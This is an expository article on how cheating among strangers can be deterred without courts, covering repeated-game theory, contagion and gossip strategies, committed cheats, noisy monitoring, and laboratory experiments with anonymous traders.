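# Reputation and enforcement among strangers: can cheating be deterred without a central court?

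## Why strangers can profit from cheating

In a large society, people trade mostly with others whom they don't know well and may never meet again. A buyer may pay a seller in another city before the parcel arrives, or a merchant may entrust cargo to an agent overseas. Whoever holds the goods or money can then keep them. Modern states use courts to deter this, since courts can seize a defaulter's property. But long-distance trade is older than effective courts, and plenty of it still takes place where courts are weak, too expensive for the sum at stake or, for illegal goods, closed to the traders. Economists and historians have therefore studied how far other arrangements can replace a court. In *Lawlessness and Economics*, Dixit lists long-term relationships, arbitration, social networks that spread information and impose sanctions, and businesses that sell enforcement for profit.

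### One trade, one meeting

Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes a trade that illustrates most of the difficulty of deterring cheating. A collector and a dealer agree to swap goods in secret. Each will leave a closed bag at a set place in a forest and pick up the other's bag elsewhere. Both know they will never deal with each other again. Either can leave an empty bag.

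Suppose the contents of each bag are worth 5 to their owner and 20 to the other trader. Each trader also has goods worth 5 at home that are not part of the deal. The table shows the value each trader ends up with, with the collector's figure first.

| | Dealer leaves a full bag | Dealer leaves an empty bag |
|---|---|---|
| **Collector leaves a full bag** | 25, 25 | 5, 30 |
| **Collector leaves an empty bag** | 30, 5 | 10, 10 |

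If the dealer has left a full bag, the collector gets 30 by cheating and 25 by trading honestly. If the dealer's bag is empty, the collector gets 10 by cheating and 5 by trading honestly. Cheating gets the collector 5 more either way, so the collector doesn't need to guess whether the dealer is honest. The dealer can reason the same way. If both cheat, each gets 10, although each would have got 25 if both had traded honestly.

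Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an experiment on it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker came up with the story of two arrested accomplices, each better off confessing whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a version in which two people can swap caps, and the same reasoning applies to any exchange in which each side can hold back its part. A player who cheats, or defects, takes the action that gains them more now at their partner's expense; the alternative is to cooperate. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. In a single exchange, the only equilibrium is for both players to hand over empty bags.

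The four payoffs come from a laboratory experiment in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future* (Camera and Casari, 2009). Only the differences between them matter to the argument, so theorists usually rescale them so that the payoff is 0 for mutual cheating and 1 for mutual cooperation, here by subtracting 10 and dividing by 15. Cheating a cooperator then yields 20/15, or 1 + 1/3, and cooperating with a cheat yields −5/15, or −1/3. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, writes g for the extra gain from cheating a cooperator and ℓ for the loss from cooperating with a cheat. In the forest trade, g = ℓ = 1/3.

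### The same two traders every month

Hofstadter then changes one condition. The collector and the dealer want a regular supply, and they agree to exchange bags once a month for as long as both live. Neither knows how long that will be.

The present value of next month's payoff depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight of the next period's payoff relative to this one's. A low δ can mean that a trader is impatient or that this exchange may well be the last. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, as John Nash noted in comments on a draft of Flood's report. If each exchange has a 95 per cent chance of leading to another, δ is 0.95 and the arrangement lasts 20 exchanges on average.

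Suppose that the dealer leaves full bags until the collector once leaves an empty one, and from then on leaves only empty bags. A collector who cheats today gains 5, once. From next month both leave empty bags, and the collector gets 10 where 25 was on offer, a loss of 15 every month. Discounted to the present, that loss is

15 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 15δ/(1 − δ).

Cheating does not pay if this is at least 5. In the rescaled payoffs the requirement is g ≤ δ/(1 − δ), which rearranges to

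**δ ≥ g/(1 + g)**.

With g = 1/3 the threshold is 0.25, so the two can trade honestly even if every exchange has a three in four chance of being their last. At δ = 0.95 the collector would give up 285 in future gains to gain 5 by cheating. Cheating is more tempting in other trades. Hofstadter's own numbers for the bags (2 each for honest trade, 0 each for two empty bags, and 4 for the cheater and −1 for the other when one side cheats) give g = 1 and a threshold of 0.5.

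The threat must also be one that the victim would carry out. Here the victim would, because leaving a full bag for someone who will leave only empty ones costs 5 a month, which makes retaliating the better choice. The loss ℓ does not affect the threshold, since nobody who keeps to the arrangement ever suffers it.

Game theorists have generalised this into the folk theorem. If players are patient enough and can observe one another's actions, they can sustain as an equilibrium almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. The theorem shows only that such outcomes are possible. Two traders who leave each other empty bags every month are also in equilibrium, however patient they are. Laboratory evidence is consistent with this. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that where cooperation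 could not be an equilibrium, it declined to low levels as players gained experience. They conclude that cooperation can last only where it is a possible equilibrium.

Honest trade depends on an uncertain ending. If both traders know which exchange is the last, they will cheat in it, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier exchange, back to the first month. Hofstadter imagines a collector who, after years of honest exchange, learns in confidence that the dealer is about to die, which reduces δ almost to zero.

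Even honest traders have accidents. Economists use "noise" to mean mistakes in acting or in observing what a partner did. If thieves spoil one exchange in twenty, and the traders cannot tell theft from cheating, permanent retaliation will end an honest partnership after twenty exchanges on average. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, considers a similar case, in which a seller's good products sometimes break. A permanent boycott after one breakdown would drive every honest seller out of business, but if customers overlooked all breakdowns, sellers would be tempted to supply shoddy goods. Customers do better to stop buying for a limited time, just long enough to make cheating unprofitable.

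Some people cheat whatever the incentives, but these committed cheats are a small problem in a fixed pair. A collector who leaves a full bag for one loses 5 and then knows that the dealer is a cheat. If δ is 0.5 and every other dealer would retaliate permanently against an empty bag, opening with a full bag is worthwhile as long as the chance that the dealer is a committed cheat is below two thirds.

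### When the partner changes

All of this assumes that the cheat meets the same victim again next month. Suppose instead that N traders are randomly paired anew each month, and that they recognise people they have met before but hear nothing about anyone else's dealings. Only the victim can then retaliate, and the chance of meeting the victim in any given month is 1/(N − 1). The cheat's expected loss falls from 15 a month to 15/(N − 1), while the gain from cheating is still 5. The same inequality then becomes δ ≥ (N − 1)/(N + 2).

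The threshold is 0.25 for two traders and 0.5 for four, which matches the figure Camera and Casari give for groups of four when players punish only those who cheated them personally. It rises to about 0.97 for a hundred traders and 0.997 for a thousand. With a thousand traders, each must expect about 334 more exchanges for honesty to be worthwhile. A grocer might expect that many, but someone selling a car will not.

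Other people could punish the cheat on the victim's behalf. If every later partner left an empty bag for anyone known to have cheated anybody, the cheat would lose the full 15 each month and the threshold would fall back to 0.25, whether there were two traders or a thousand. Wolitzky makes the general point that when everyone sees everything, the patience that cooperation requires does not depend on group size. Cheating is harder to deter in a large group because the next partner usually doesn't know what happened in the last exchange. Traders might then turn to methods that a fixed pair never needed, such as punishing whomever they meet next, so that one act of cheating spreads by contagion, or consulting some record of past conduct.

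Committed cheats also do more harm when traders keep changing partners. The collector who dealt with one person lost 5 only once in finding out that the person was a cheat. A trader who meets a new stranger every month faces the same risk every month, because nothing learned about the last partner helps with the next.

Then there is the possibility of leaving. Imagine that traders may stay with a partner or walk away and find another, and that newcomers get full trust at once. A cheat can take 30 from one partner, leave, take 30 from the next and go on like that indefinitely, while honest traders make 25. No value of δ removes this advantage, because the future that was supposed to discipline the cheat now consists of fresh victims. Deterrence requires that carrying on with the present partner be worth strictly more than starting again. Cabral describes a seller who manages the same trick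 without going anywhere: the seller offers a poor product at a high price, drops the trading name and comes back under a new one. (The freedom to leave helps honest traders too, since they can refuse a partner they distrust, but only if they have some grounds for distrust.)

### Two things that people call reputation

Most people would hesitate to buy a watch from a stranger on a subway platform but would buy the same one from an established jeweller. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) use this example to introduce reputation in *Reputations in Repeated Games*. There are two quite different explanations of why the jeweller deserves their trust.

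One reason is that the jeweller has more to lose, as Cabral's simplest model shows. A seller charges 1 for a product that works, and making it work takes effort e, which the buyer cannot see before paying. An honest seller earns 1 − e in every period, while a cheat earns 1 today and never sells again. Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating if δ ≥ e, which is the fixed-pair condition with g equal to e/(1 − e). The same condition applies if each buyer comes only once, provided that each can see how the seller treated earlier buyers. Reputation in this sense deters cheating because the seller fears losing future trade.

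The other explanation is that reputation is information about a trader's type, which buyers infer in the jeweller's case from past sales. Suppose that one seller in ten is honest by nature and that the rest cheat half the time. A buyer who knows only this gives a new seller a 10 per cent chance of being honest by nature. That chance rises to 47 per cent after three honest sales and 78 per cent after five, because a seller who cheats half the time would rarely make five honest sales in a row. Cabral distinguishes the two explanations by whether people expect a trader to *do* something or to *be* something.

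A long clean history means something different in each account. In the deterrent account, as Mailath and Samuelson stress, ten honest sales give buyers no additional reason to expect an eleventh, since the seller faces the same choice as at the start. In the information account, buyers have learned something about the seller, and an ordinary seller may find it worthwhile to imitate an honest one to influence what they learn. Mailath and Samuelson show that even if buyers see only some small chance that a seller always makes an effort, a sufficiently patient ordinary seller can win their confidence by persistently making one, which eliminates the equilibria in which it earns little.

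Real traders probably face both at once. When sales fall after a bad review, buyers may be punishing the seller or simply have concluded that the seller is unreliable, and the fall in sales alone does not show which.

### Courts and intermediaries

Whether strangers can do without a central court depends on what counts as a court. A central court can compel payment from people who ignore its decisions, or punish them, whether or not they accept its authority. An intermediary is a third party that may keep records, give rulings, hold money or exclude traders, but cannot use force.

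Suppose that a court in the forest trade catches half of all cheats and fines each of them 12. The expected fine of 6 exceeds the 5 that cheating gains, whatever the other trader has done, so two people who will never meet again can trade honestly. They don't need patience, memory or a reputation. An intermediary that only gives rulings could not help these two, because it can deter cheating only through future dealings.

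Where there are such dealings, a ruling can help deter cheating even without force behind it. Wolitzky describes a model by Hadfield and Weingast (2012) in which one seller deals repeatedly with two buyers who cannot talk to each other. Suppose cheating one buyer gains the seller 5 and each buyer's future custom is worth 4. A boycott by the victim alone is too weak to deter the seller, but a boycott by both would cost the seller 8. A third party who hears the buyers' complaints can coordinate their boycotts without penalizing the seller directly, by publicly announcing whether the seller cheated so that the second buyer knows when to stop buying.

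Escrow comes closer to being a central court. An escrow agent holds the buyer's payment until the buyer confirms delivery, so it can protect even a single exchange. But the agent controls only money that the buyer handed over voluntarily, and a trader who dislikes the terms can stay away, whereas nobody can decline a court's jurisdiction that way.

Courts depend on more than force, because the people who run them need a reason to do the job. In a model by Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), the enforcer gives something up each time it punishes someone, and does so only because the rest of the community would otherwise stop cooperating. Private arrangements, in turn, often have a court to fall back on. Many of the mechanisms that Dixit studies continue to operate in countries with strong legal systems, where a serious enough dispute can still end up before a judge. A case in which traders mostly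 behaved is therefore good evidence for enforcement without a court only if going to court was impossible, or was so slow and expensive for the sums involved that cheats had no reason to fear it.

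## A society with no names and no records

Suppose that N traders cannot recognise one another. Each month they meet in randomly chosen pairs and exchange bags as before. Each trader sees only what is in the bag they pick up, hears nothing about other exchanges and has no records to consult. Economists call this anonymous random matching. Retaliating against the person who cheated already worked poorly among a thousand traders, and it is now impossible because a victim who meets the cheat again will not recognise them.

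### Punishing whoever comes next

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that honest trade can be an equilibrium even when each trader knows only their own experience. Under what economists now call a contagion strategy, traders leave full bags until they find an empty one, then leave empty bags for everyone. The victim of a cheat starts cheating the next month, the victim's next partner starts the month after, and eventually the first cheater receives empty bags too. Innocent people suffer along the way, but an honest trader who foresees this has a reason not to start cheating.

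At first the number of cheats roughly doubles every month, because nearly every cheat meets someone who is still honest. Growth slows as cheats increasingly meet one another. A trader stays honest only by meeting another honest trader, so the honest share of the population next month is roughly the square of this month's share. In a society of 1,000 that starts with one cheat, about 64 per cent of traders are cheats after ten months and 98 per cent after twelve. In any large society of N traders, cheating spreads to most of them in about log₂ N months.

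This gives a rough test of whether the threat deters. Suppose that someone who starts cheating can go on cheating honest partners for T months, gaining g each time, and after that finds only empty bags and loses 1 a month. Cheating does not pay if

g(1 + δ + … + δ^(T−1)) ≤ δ^T + δ^(T+1) + …,

which simplifies to **δ^T ≥ g/(1 + g)**. When T is 1 this is the condition for a fixed pair. With g = 1/3 and T = log₂ N, traders need the following discount factors. The other two columns show what they would need if they could recognise one another but only victims retaliated, and if everyone saw every exchange.

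| Number of traders | Only the victim retaliates | Contagion among anonymous traders | Everyone sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999997 | 0.93 | 0.25 |

At δ = 0.95, contagion can deter cheating even in a society of roughly 130 million, because the punishment can take up to 27 months to arrive and still deter. The maximum population falls sharply as the temptation to cheat grows. With g = 1, as in Hofstadter's version of the bags, the punishment must arrive within about 13 months, and deterrence fails once there are more than about 12,000 traders.

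Wolitzky states that, in general, contagion strategies form a Nash equilibrium when (1 − δ) log N is small. Log N only doubles when a society grows from a thousand people to a million, so 1 − δ has to be about half as large. No other scheme that spreads news through meetings in pairs can do much better, because at most 2^t people can know of a cheat after t months.

### Why a victim may prefer not to retaliate

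A Nash equilibrium requires only that no honest trader would want to start cheating, not that a victim would want to carry out the punishment. In a fixed pair, the victim does want to, because the partner will leave only empty bags from now on. In a large anonymous society, next month's partner is almost certainly honest, so the victim lacks that reason to punish.

When g = 1/3, a very patient trader who finds an empty bag in the first month does better to leave a full bag in the second. Only the cheat and the victim have been involved so far. If both cheat in the second month, there will be four cheats in the third, but only three if the victim leaves a full bag. Starting from three delays the general collapse by about 0.4 of a month, which is worth at least 0.4 to the victim, while cheating at once gains only 0.33. But if victims hold back, the threat that deters the original cheat is weaker.

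Theorists therefore require a sequential equilibrium, in which traders would still want to follow their strategies after someone has cheated, given sensible beliefs about what has happened. Kandori obtained one by assuming that ℓ, the loss from cooperating with a cheat, is large. A victim then stops leaving full bags because the risk of meeting another cheat is too great. But Pei (2023) notes in *Lecture 16*, part of a course on repeated games, that ℓ has to become implausibly large as the group grows.

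Ellison (1994) solved the problem in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* by making the punishment milder. At the end of each month, everyone sees the same random number, such as the result of a public lottery. If the number is above a certain level, there is an amnesty, and all traders go back to leaving full bags, whatever they have experienced. Otherwise, the contagion continues.

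Amnesties must be rare enough that honest traders fear starting contagion, but frequent enough that victims are willing to spread it. Frequent amnesties make victims more willing because holding back only delays a collapse that, with an amnesty, may never come. Ellison showed that one probability of amnesty can satisfy both requirements. The more cheats there already are, the less one more speeds up the collapse, and so the less a trader gains by holding back. If amnesties are just frequent enough to make a trader who has met only honest partners indifferent between cheating and not cheating, then a victim, who knows that contagion is already under way, will prefer to cheat.

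If contagion continues each month with probability q, it affects a trader with discount factor δ much as contagion that never stopped would affect one with discount factor qδ. In the society of 1,000, contagion that never stops leaves honest traders indifferent at a discount factor of about 0.87. If their actual discount factor is 0.95, q should be 0.87/0.95, or about 0.92, which means an amnesty in about 8 per cent of months, or about once a year.

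Ellison's argument also works without the lottery if traders are very patient. They can treat their dealings as several separate games played in rotation. At δ = 0.99 they might run thirteen, so that someone who finds an empty bag in month 1 retaliates only in months 14, 27 and so on. Within each game the next exchange is thirteen months away, so the effective discount factor is 0.99¹³, or about 0.88, which again brings the punishment close to the level at which honest traders are indifferent. Wolitzky calls the realism of such strategies debatable, and they require everyone to know the same calendar and calculate the same threshold. They show that the incentives can be made consistent, but laboratory experiments are needed to test whether real people punish strangers this way.

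### When the victim is a buyer

Contagion is easier to sustain in the prisoner's dilemma because a victim who cheats the next partner at least gains g. Many trades offer no such gain. *Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) considers sellers who choose between good and shoddy work, and buyers who choose between an expensive product, which is the better buy only if the work is good, and a cheap one. If the buyer chooses the expensive product, good work gives each side 2, while shoddy work gives the seller 3 and the buyer loses 1. If the buyer chooses the cheap product, good work gives the buyer 1 and the seller loses 1, while shoddy work gives both 0.

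If one of ten sellers cheats one of ten buyers in the first month, the next seller that buyer meets is honest with probability 9/10. Trusting that seller gives the buyer 1.7 on average, while playing safe gives only 0.9. Punishing the seller by playing safe therefore lowers the buyer's average payoff by 0.8 immediately, and it also turns another seller into a cheat, so the buyer has no immediate or future reason to punish. Deb and González-Díaz prove that with more than two sellers, this kind of contagion cannot sustain honest trade in every month, however patient the traders are.

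The solution is to postpone the punishment. During a long opening phase, sellers do good work, and a buyer who gets shoddy work carries on as if nothing had happened. In a shorter second phase, all sellers do shoddy work and buyers tolerate it. Honest trade then resumes for good. Buyers who met a cheat in the opening phase start punishing when that phase ends. Punishing is worthwhile by then because they assume that the seller began cheating in the first month and has kept it up, in which case most other buyers have met the same seller and are about to start punishing too.

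The months of shoddy work cover one exception. A buyer who happened to meet the cheat in every month of the opening phase would know that nobody else had noticed the cheating. Because sellers are doing shoddy work anyway, even this buyer gains immediately by switching to the cheap product. Deb and González-Díaz consider their strategies plausible, but the argument depends on buyers holding a quite specific belief about when the cheating started.

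Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved a general folk theorem for anonymous random matching. It holds in sequential equilibrium for almost any game between two partners, but covers only payoffs that players can achieve without recognising one another. The proof uses more intricate methods than contagion, and some of them single out individuals despite the anonymity. Wolitzky gives an example in which one designated player cheats for a fixed number of periods while everyone else cooperates. If a second player also cheats, the others can detect it statistically from how often they are cheated.

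These are strong results, and Wolitzky admits that they may seem too good to be true. The proofs hold the size of the society fixed and assume that its members are as patient as necessary. They also assume that everyone is rational and, in the basic versions, that nobody makes a mistake. Kandori thought that such norms might be rare mainly because a little noise would damage them. Ellison replied that amnesties limit the damage, so traders can still cooperate most of the time if they make few enough mistakes. But how few depends on the size of the group. If each of 1,000 traders slips up once in 1,000 months on average, somebody slips up in 63 per cent of months, and a yearly amnesty is too infrequent to restore cooperation for long.

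### A few people who always cheat

Committed cheats do more harm than occasional mistakes. After an amnesty, someone who cheated by mistake is honest again, but a committed cheat immediately sets off a new round of contagion. Ellison recognised that a single such "crazy" player would defeat contagion strategies in a large population.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that no strategy can sustain cooperation in a large anonymous society if each trader has some fixed probability ε, however small, of being a committed cheat, independently of the others. As the society grows, the average payoff in every Nash equilibrium approaches what traders would get if everyone cheated. Economists call this an anti-folk theorem because it rules out cooperation. It holds for any discount factor below 1, so making traders more patient would not help.

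The proof starts with a trader who is free to choose and imitates a committed cheat for good. If the society contains n committed cheats, everyone else will now have exactly the experiences they would have had with n + 1, so they can punish the imitator only through their reaction to one more committed cheat. In a large society, the number of cheats is so uncertain that n and n + 1 are almost equally likely, and on average the reaction to one more must be slight. It could be severe at a particular point, for example if all traders stopped cooperating once there were more than twelve cheats, but any one trader is unlikely to raise the number from twelve to thirteen. Since imitation goes almost unpunished and cheating always yields a higher immediate payoff, any equilibrium must contain very little honest behaviour for cheats to exploit.

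An earlier version, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), gives a formula that shows how quickly this happens. When g = ℓ = 1/3, the average payoff of traders who are not committed cheats can be at most four times the probability of the single most likely number of cheats. If one trader in a hundred is a committed cheat, the limit is about 0.5 in a society of 1,000, compared with a payoff of 1 from honest trade throughout. It falls to 0.16 among 10,000 traders and 0.05 among 100,000. By contrast, the rough calculation for contagion at δ = 0.95 allowed honest trade among 130 million.

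Deterrence fails because people are uncertain how many cheats there are. If everyone knew there were exactly ten, an eleventh would in principle be noticeable and the theorem would not apply. But nobody in a large anonymous society is likely to know the exact number.

In the same paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky describe anonymous cooperation as a public good. Giving an unknown partner a full bag costs the giver something and benefits every other trader equally in expectation, so it is as hard to sustain as any voluntary contribution from a large crowd. They suggest that people might respond by dealing within smaller groups. If the gains from honest trade grow in proportion to group size, and one committed cheat destroys them all, as happens under contagion, the best size is about 1/ε, where ε is the share of committed cheats in the population. With one cheat per hundred people, that means groups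 of about a hundred, each with only a 37 per cent chance of containing no cheat. On this account, people keep to small circles because large ones are more likely to contain a committed cheat, not because people are impatient.

### Familiar faces and gossip

Complete anonymity is an extreme assumption, since most traders can recognise and remember those they have dealt with. If the same two traders meet often enough, so that (1 − δ)N is small, retaliation by the victim alone is enough to deter cheating.

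Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, study the opposite case, in which everyone trades often but rarely with the same person. If 1,000 traders each meet one partner a month, any two of them meet about once in 83 years. At δ = 0.95, a trader can expect only about 20 exchanges in total, nearly all with different partners. Again, each trader has a small independent chance of being a committed cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that if (1 − δ)N is large and traders learn only from what their own partners do, cooperation almost disappears, as it does among anonymous traders.

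Deterrence fails here because traders learn too slowly who has cheated. Committed cheats make collective punishment useless, so punishment must target particular people, and it must come from people other than the victim. Those people need to find out who deserves it. Without speech, a partner can signal only with a full or an empty bag, which amounts to one yes-or-no answer a month. Tracking the conduct of N people takes a number of answers proportional to N, and by the time they have arrived, the punishment is too distant to matter.

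Sugaya and Wolitzky derive this from a result about voting. In a close vote among N people, one person's vote decides the outcome with a probability of about 1/√N. If there are k yes-or-no outcomes to decide, the way to give individuals the most influence is to split them into k groups that vote separately, which raises the probability to about √(k/N). One trader's character has a similarly limited average effect on what another trader can observe in k answers. Seeing a few extra facts each month, such as the latest actions of ten traders picked at random, does not change the conclusion. (Seeing how the next partner behaved last time can help, because it concerns the one person about to receive a bag.)

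If traders can talk, cooperation becomes possible again. In the simplest scheme, each trader keeps a blacklist of people known to have cheated an honest partner. Partners compare lists before exchanging bags, then leave a full bag for anyone who is not on their list and an empty one for anyone who is. News of a cheat reaches nearly everyone within a number of months proportional to log N, even if the cheat refuses to pass it on. The scheme works when (1 − δ) log N is small, which is also the condition for contagion to work when there are no committed cheats.

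Gossip spreads no faster than contagion, but it identifies the cheater, so everyone else can go on trading honestly. This requires conversations to carry a lot of information. A blacklist for 1,000 traders has 1,000 yes-or-no entries, whereas a bag conveys only one. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that when pairs meet rarely, the number of different messages available to each trader must grow exponentially with the size of the society. They add that this shows only that traders need some means of communication that can carry as much information as gossip, not that they must literally gossip.

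Blacklists have weaknesses too. Under the simplest rule, a trader who leaves an empty bag for a known cheat might be blacklisted for it, but listing only those who cheated a cooperating partner easily fixes this. A harder problem arises in the unlikely event that most of the society are committed cheats. A trader who learns this has little reason to keep cooperating with the few honest people left. Others may worry that their partners have learned it, or that their partners suspect them of having learned it, so cooperation can break down even where most people are honest. The basic scheme is therefore only an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a little by departing from it. Sugaya and Wolitzky also construct an exact equilibrium, but it requires much more complicated strategies.

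They also assume that committed cheats lie only for their own gain. A cheat will lie to get a full bag but won't try to ruin honest traders out of malice, and they leave out people who would. This limits how far the result supports trusting real gossip, where malicious accusations are a familiar problem.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) later stated the underlying requirement more generally in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*. A large society that probably contains some committed cheats can cooperate only if it can hold a cheat's payoff below the average for everyone else. Traders who recognise one another can do this, at least if they know who has cheated, because they can refuse full bags to a cheat and continue to give them to one another. It is harder when the whole community shares the benefit of an individual's effort. In their example, contributions to a public good collapse even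 if members can reward contributors with money, but can survive if the group can fine those who do not contribute. Collecting such fines from unwilling members would require a central court.

### How much information a large group needs

Traders who rely on gossip have to piece together the facts about one another themselves. In other settings everyone sees the same public information, and *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows how much of it a large group needs.

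Suppose a group has an alarm that sounds whenever at least one member has cheated. If nobody ever makes a mistake, this yes-or-no signal can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because the first person to cheat would set it off and everyone could stop cooperating. But if each member accidentally cheats 1 per cent of the time, the alarm in a group of 1,000 will be silent only about once in 23,000 periods. It deters nobody because it sounds almost all the time, whether or not any particular person meant to cheat.

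Sugaya and Wolitzky define C as the most information that the public signal can reveal, on average, about what individuals have done. They prove that cooperation is impossible if C/N, the information per member in each period, is much smaller than 1 − δ. The information must therefore grow in proportion to the size of the group. If δ = 0.95, a group of 100,000 would need about 5,000 yes-or-no facts a month, ignoring constants, which no single price or total could supply.

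If the group publishes what a randomly chosen share of its members did each period, and can punish them individually, patient members can cooperate. These random audits require only slightly more information than the theorem's minimum, by a factor of log N.

Punishing everyone together is far less effective. Suppose the whole group is punished whenever the number of good results falls below some threshold. If the threshold is close to the usual number, ordinary accidents will trigger the punishment so often that most of the gains from cooperation are lost. If it is low enough to avoid this, the chance that one person's conduct determines whether the group is punished becomes exponentially small. Members would then need patience that grows exponentially with N, which in practice rules out collective punishment in large groups with independent accidents.

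Sugaya and Wolitzky point to the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a cartel of more than 7,000 producers who account for over 90 per cent of Canadian output. It monitors each member's sales, and those who break its rules can face searches of their sugar shacks, seizure of their syrup and fines. Members do not seem to comply out of fear of a price war. The case illustrates individual monitoring and punishment, but it is weak evidence about enforcement without a court, because the government approves the cartel and offenders can face legal action.

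When traders meet in random pairs, each sees what one partner did, so someone observes every act of cheating. The group's total information grows with the number of traders, while the information per person stays the same. The difficulty is that these observations are scattered among people who cannot pool them. Gossip can pool them slowly, and a central register of everyone's conduct could do so at once.

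### Accidents and small stakes

Even traders who know something of their partner's past have to allow for exchanges that fail when nobody cheated. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) studies a very large community in which each trader remains active next period with probability γ. An exchange succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate and always fails if either cheats. Traders can see whether each of a partner's past exchanges succeeded, but not who was at fault for the failures. They therefore know more than the anonymous traders did, and the model has no traders who always cheat.

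Fudenberg and Wolitzky propose a tolerant form of contagion. After a failed exchange, a trader becomes a permanent outcast only with a probability just high enough to deter cheating. Honest traders cheat any outcast they meet, but this puts a failed exchange on their own records, so they may become outcasts too, even if they never had an accident themselves.

This is the best the community can do if partners never settle for mutual cheating when both could gain by agreeing to cooperate. (Less natural strategies can sometimes do better, but they require outcasts to keep cheating each other when both would gain by cooperating.) Cooperation is possible only if p is at least 4g/(1 + g)². At least three in four honest exchanges must succeed when g = 1/3, and at least eight in nine when g = 1/2. If g is above 1, no level of reliability is enough.

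The table compares the community with a fixed pair for g = 1/3, using the paper's formulas and assuming that traders live long enough or are patient enough. A value of 1 would mean that everyone always cooperated.

| Chance that an honest exchange succeeds | Fixed pair | Community with tolerant contagion | Community in which traders may refuse to deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
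| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| 0.70 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.73 |

Accidents hurt the community much more than the pair, because in a pair they affect only the two people involved. A greater temptation to cheat also widens the gap. Dealing with many partners can still be worthwhile if it makes trade productive enough to outweigh this loss, for instance by allowing people to specialise.

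Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are best suited to small stakes, such as advice or a job recommendation, and lasting partnerships to large ones. This follows if the temptation to cheat grows faster than the value of cooperating as the stakes rise. Economists often assume that it does, but Fudenberg and Wolitzky know of no direct evidence for this.

The last column shows how much a community gains when its members can decline a deal. Without that option, an honest trader who meets an outcast has only one safe choice, which is to cheat. If the trader can decline, no exchange takes place, so no failure goes on the trader's record and the contagion stops there.

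## Laboratory societies of anonymous strangers

To test whether real people punish strangers as Kandori and Ellison described, Camera and Casari recruited 160 undergraduates at Purdue University and had them play the forest trade on computers for money. The computer placed the students in groups of four and split each group into two random pairs every period. After each period it drew a number from 1 to 100 and ended the game if the number was above 95, so δ was 0.95. Each student played five games and never shared a group with the same person twice.

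Cheating spreads fast in a group of four. A player who cheats gains 5. In the next period, that player has a one in three chance of meeting the victim, who now cheats too, and a two in three chance of meeting someone honest, after which all four cheat. Cheating is not worthwhile if δ is at least 0.443. The threshold would be 0.25 if everyone reacted to any cheating and 0.5 if only the victim retaliated.

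Victims also have a reason to retaliate, which they often lack in a large society. A victim who holds back loses 5 immediately and gains at most 4.4 on average from delaying the group's collapse. Full cooperation was therefore a possible equilibrium by a wide margin, even without Ellison's amnesties.

### What players could see and do

Camera and Casari compared four versions of the game, with 40 students in each. The last column shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the groups achieved.

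| What players could see or do | Cooperation in first period | Cooperation in all periods | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| See only their own exchanges | 73.5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| See everyone's actions, without names | 70.5% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| See only their own exchanges, but pay to punish a partner | 84.5% | 74.2% | 65.2% |
| See everyone's actions, with names | 87.0% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

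Anonymous strangers who saw only their own exchanges cooperated more often than not. Cooperation rose with practice, from 55.2 per cent in the first two games to 66.5 per cent in the last two. Camera and Casari had not expected the increase, since cooperation had declined in earlier experiments with random pairs.

Showing players everyone's actions without names made no difference to cooperation. Such information lowers the threshold for δ from 0.443 to 0.25, but both figures are far below 0.95, so in theory players could have cooperated fully either way. Adding names raised cooperation substantially, and about 38 per cent of the groups with names cooperated more than 98 per cent of the time. But a player in a group of four meets each of the others every third period on average, so a group with names is close to a set of overlapping partnerships, in which retaliation by the victim alone is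 enough to deter cheating. This advantage would not carry over to a thousand traders who hardly ever meet twice.

In the punishment version, a player who had seen the partner's action could pay 5 to reduce that partner's earnings by 10. A self-interested player would never do this, because it costs money and nobody outside the pair finds out. Yet players who had cooperated and been cheated paid to punish 58 per cent of the time. Those who punished cooperated with their next partner in 75.5 per cent of cases, against 46.7 per cent for victims who did not. Cheats who had been punished were only slightly more likely to cooperate next time (34.5 against 24.1 per cent), and this difference is less clear after controlling for other factors. Camera and Casari conclude that punishment helped mainly by giving victims an alternative to cheating the next person. Some of the gap between victims who punished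 and those who did not may reflect the kind of people who choose to punish.

The software collected these fines, which matters for whether traders need a court. Outside the laboratory, a trader whose partner has left with the goods usually cannot take 10 from the partner, however much the trader is willing to pay to do so.

Each version had only two sessions, and the statistical tests treat every group as independent even though the same students appeared in several groups. The differences of 15 and 22 percentage points are large enough that these problems are unlikely to overturn them, but the exact figures are less certain.

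### How people actually punished

In the basic anonymous version, a player whose partner had cheated was 43 to 55 percentage points less likely to cooperate afterwards, whoever the next partners were, and this effect showed no sign of fading. On average, victims therefore reacted somewhat as the contagion strategy requires.

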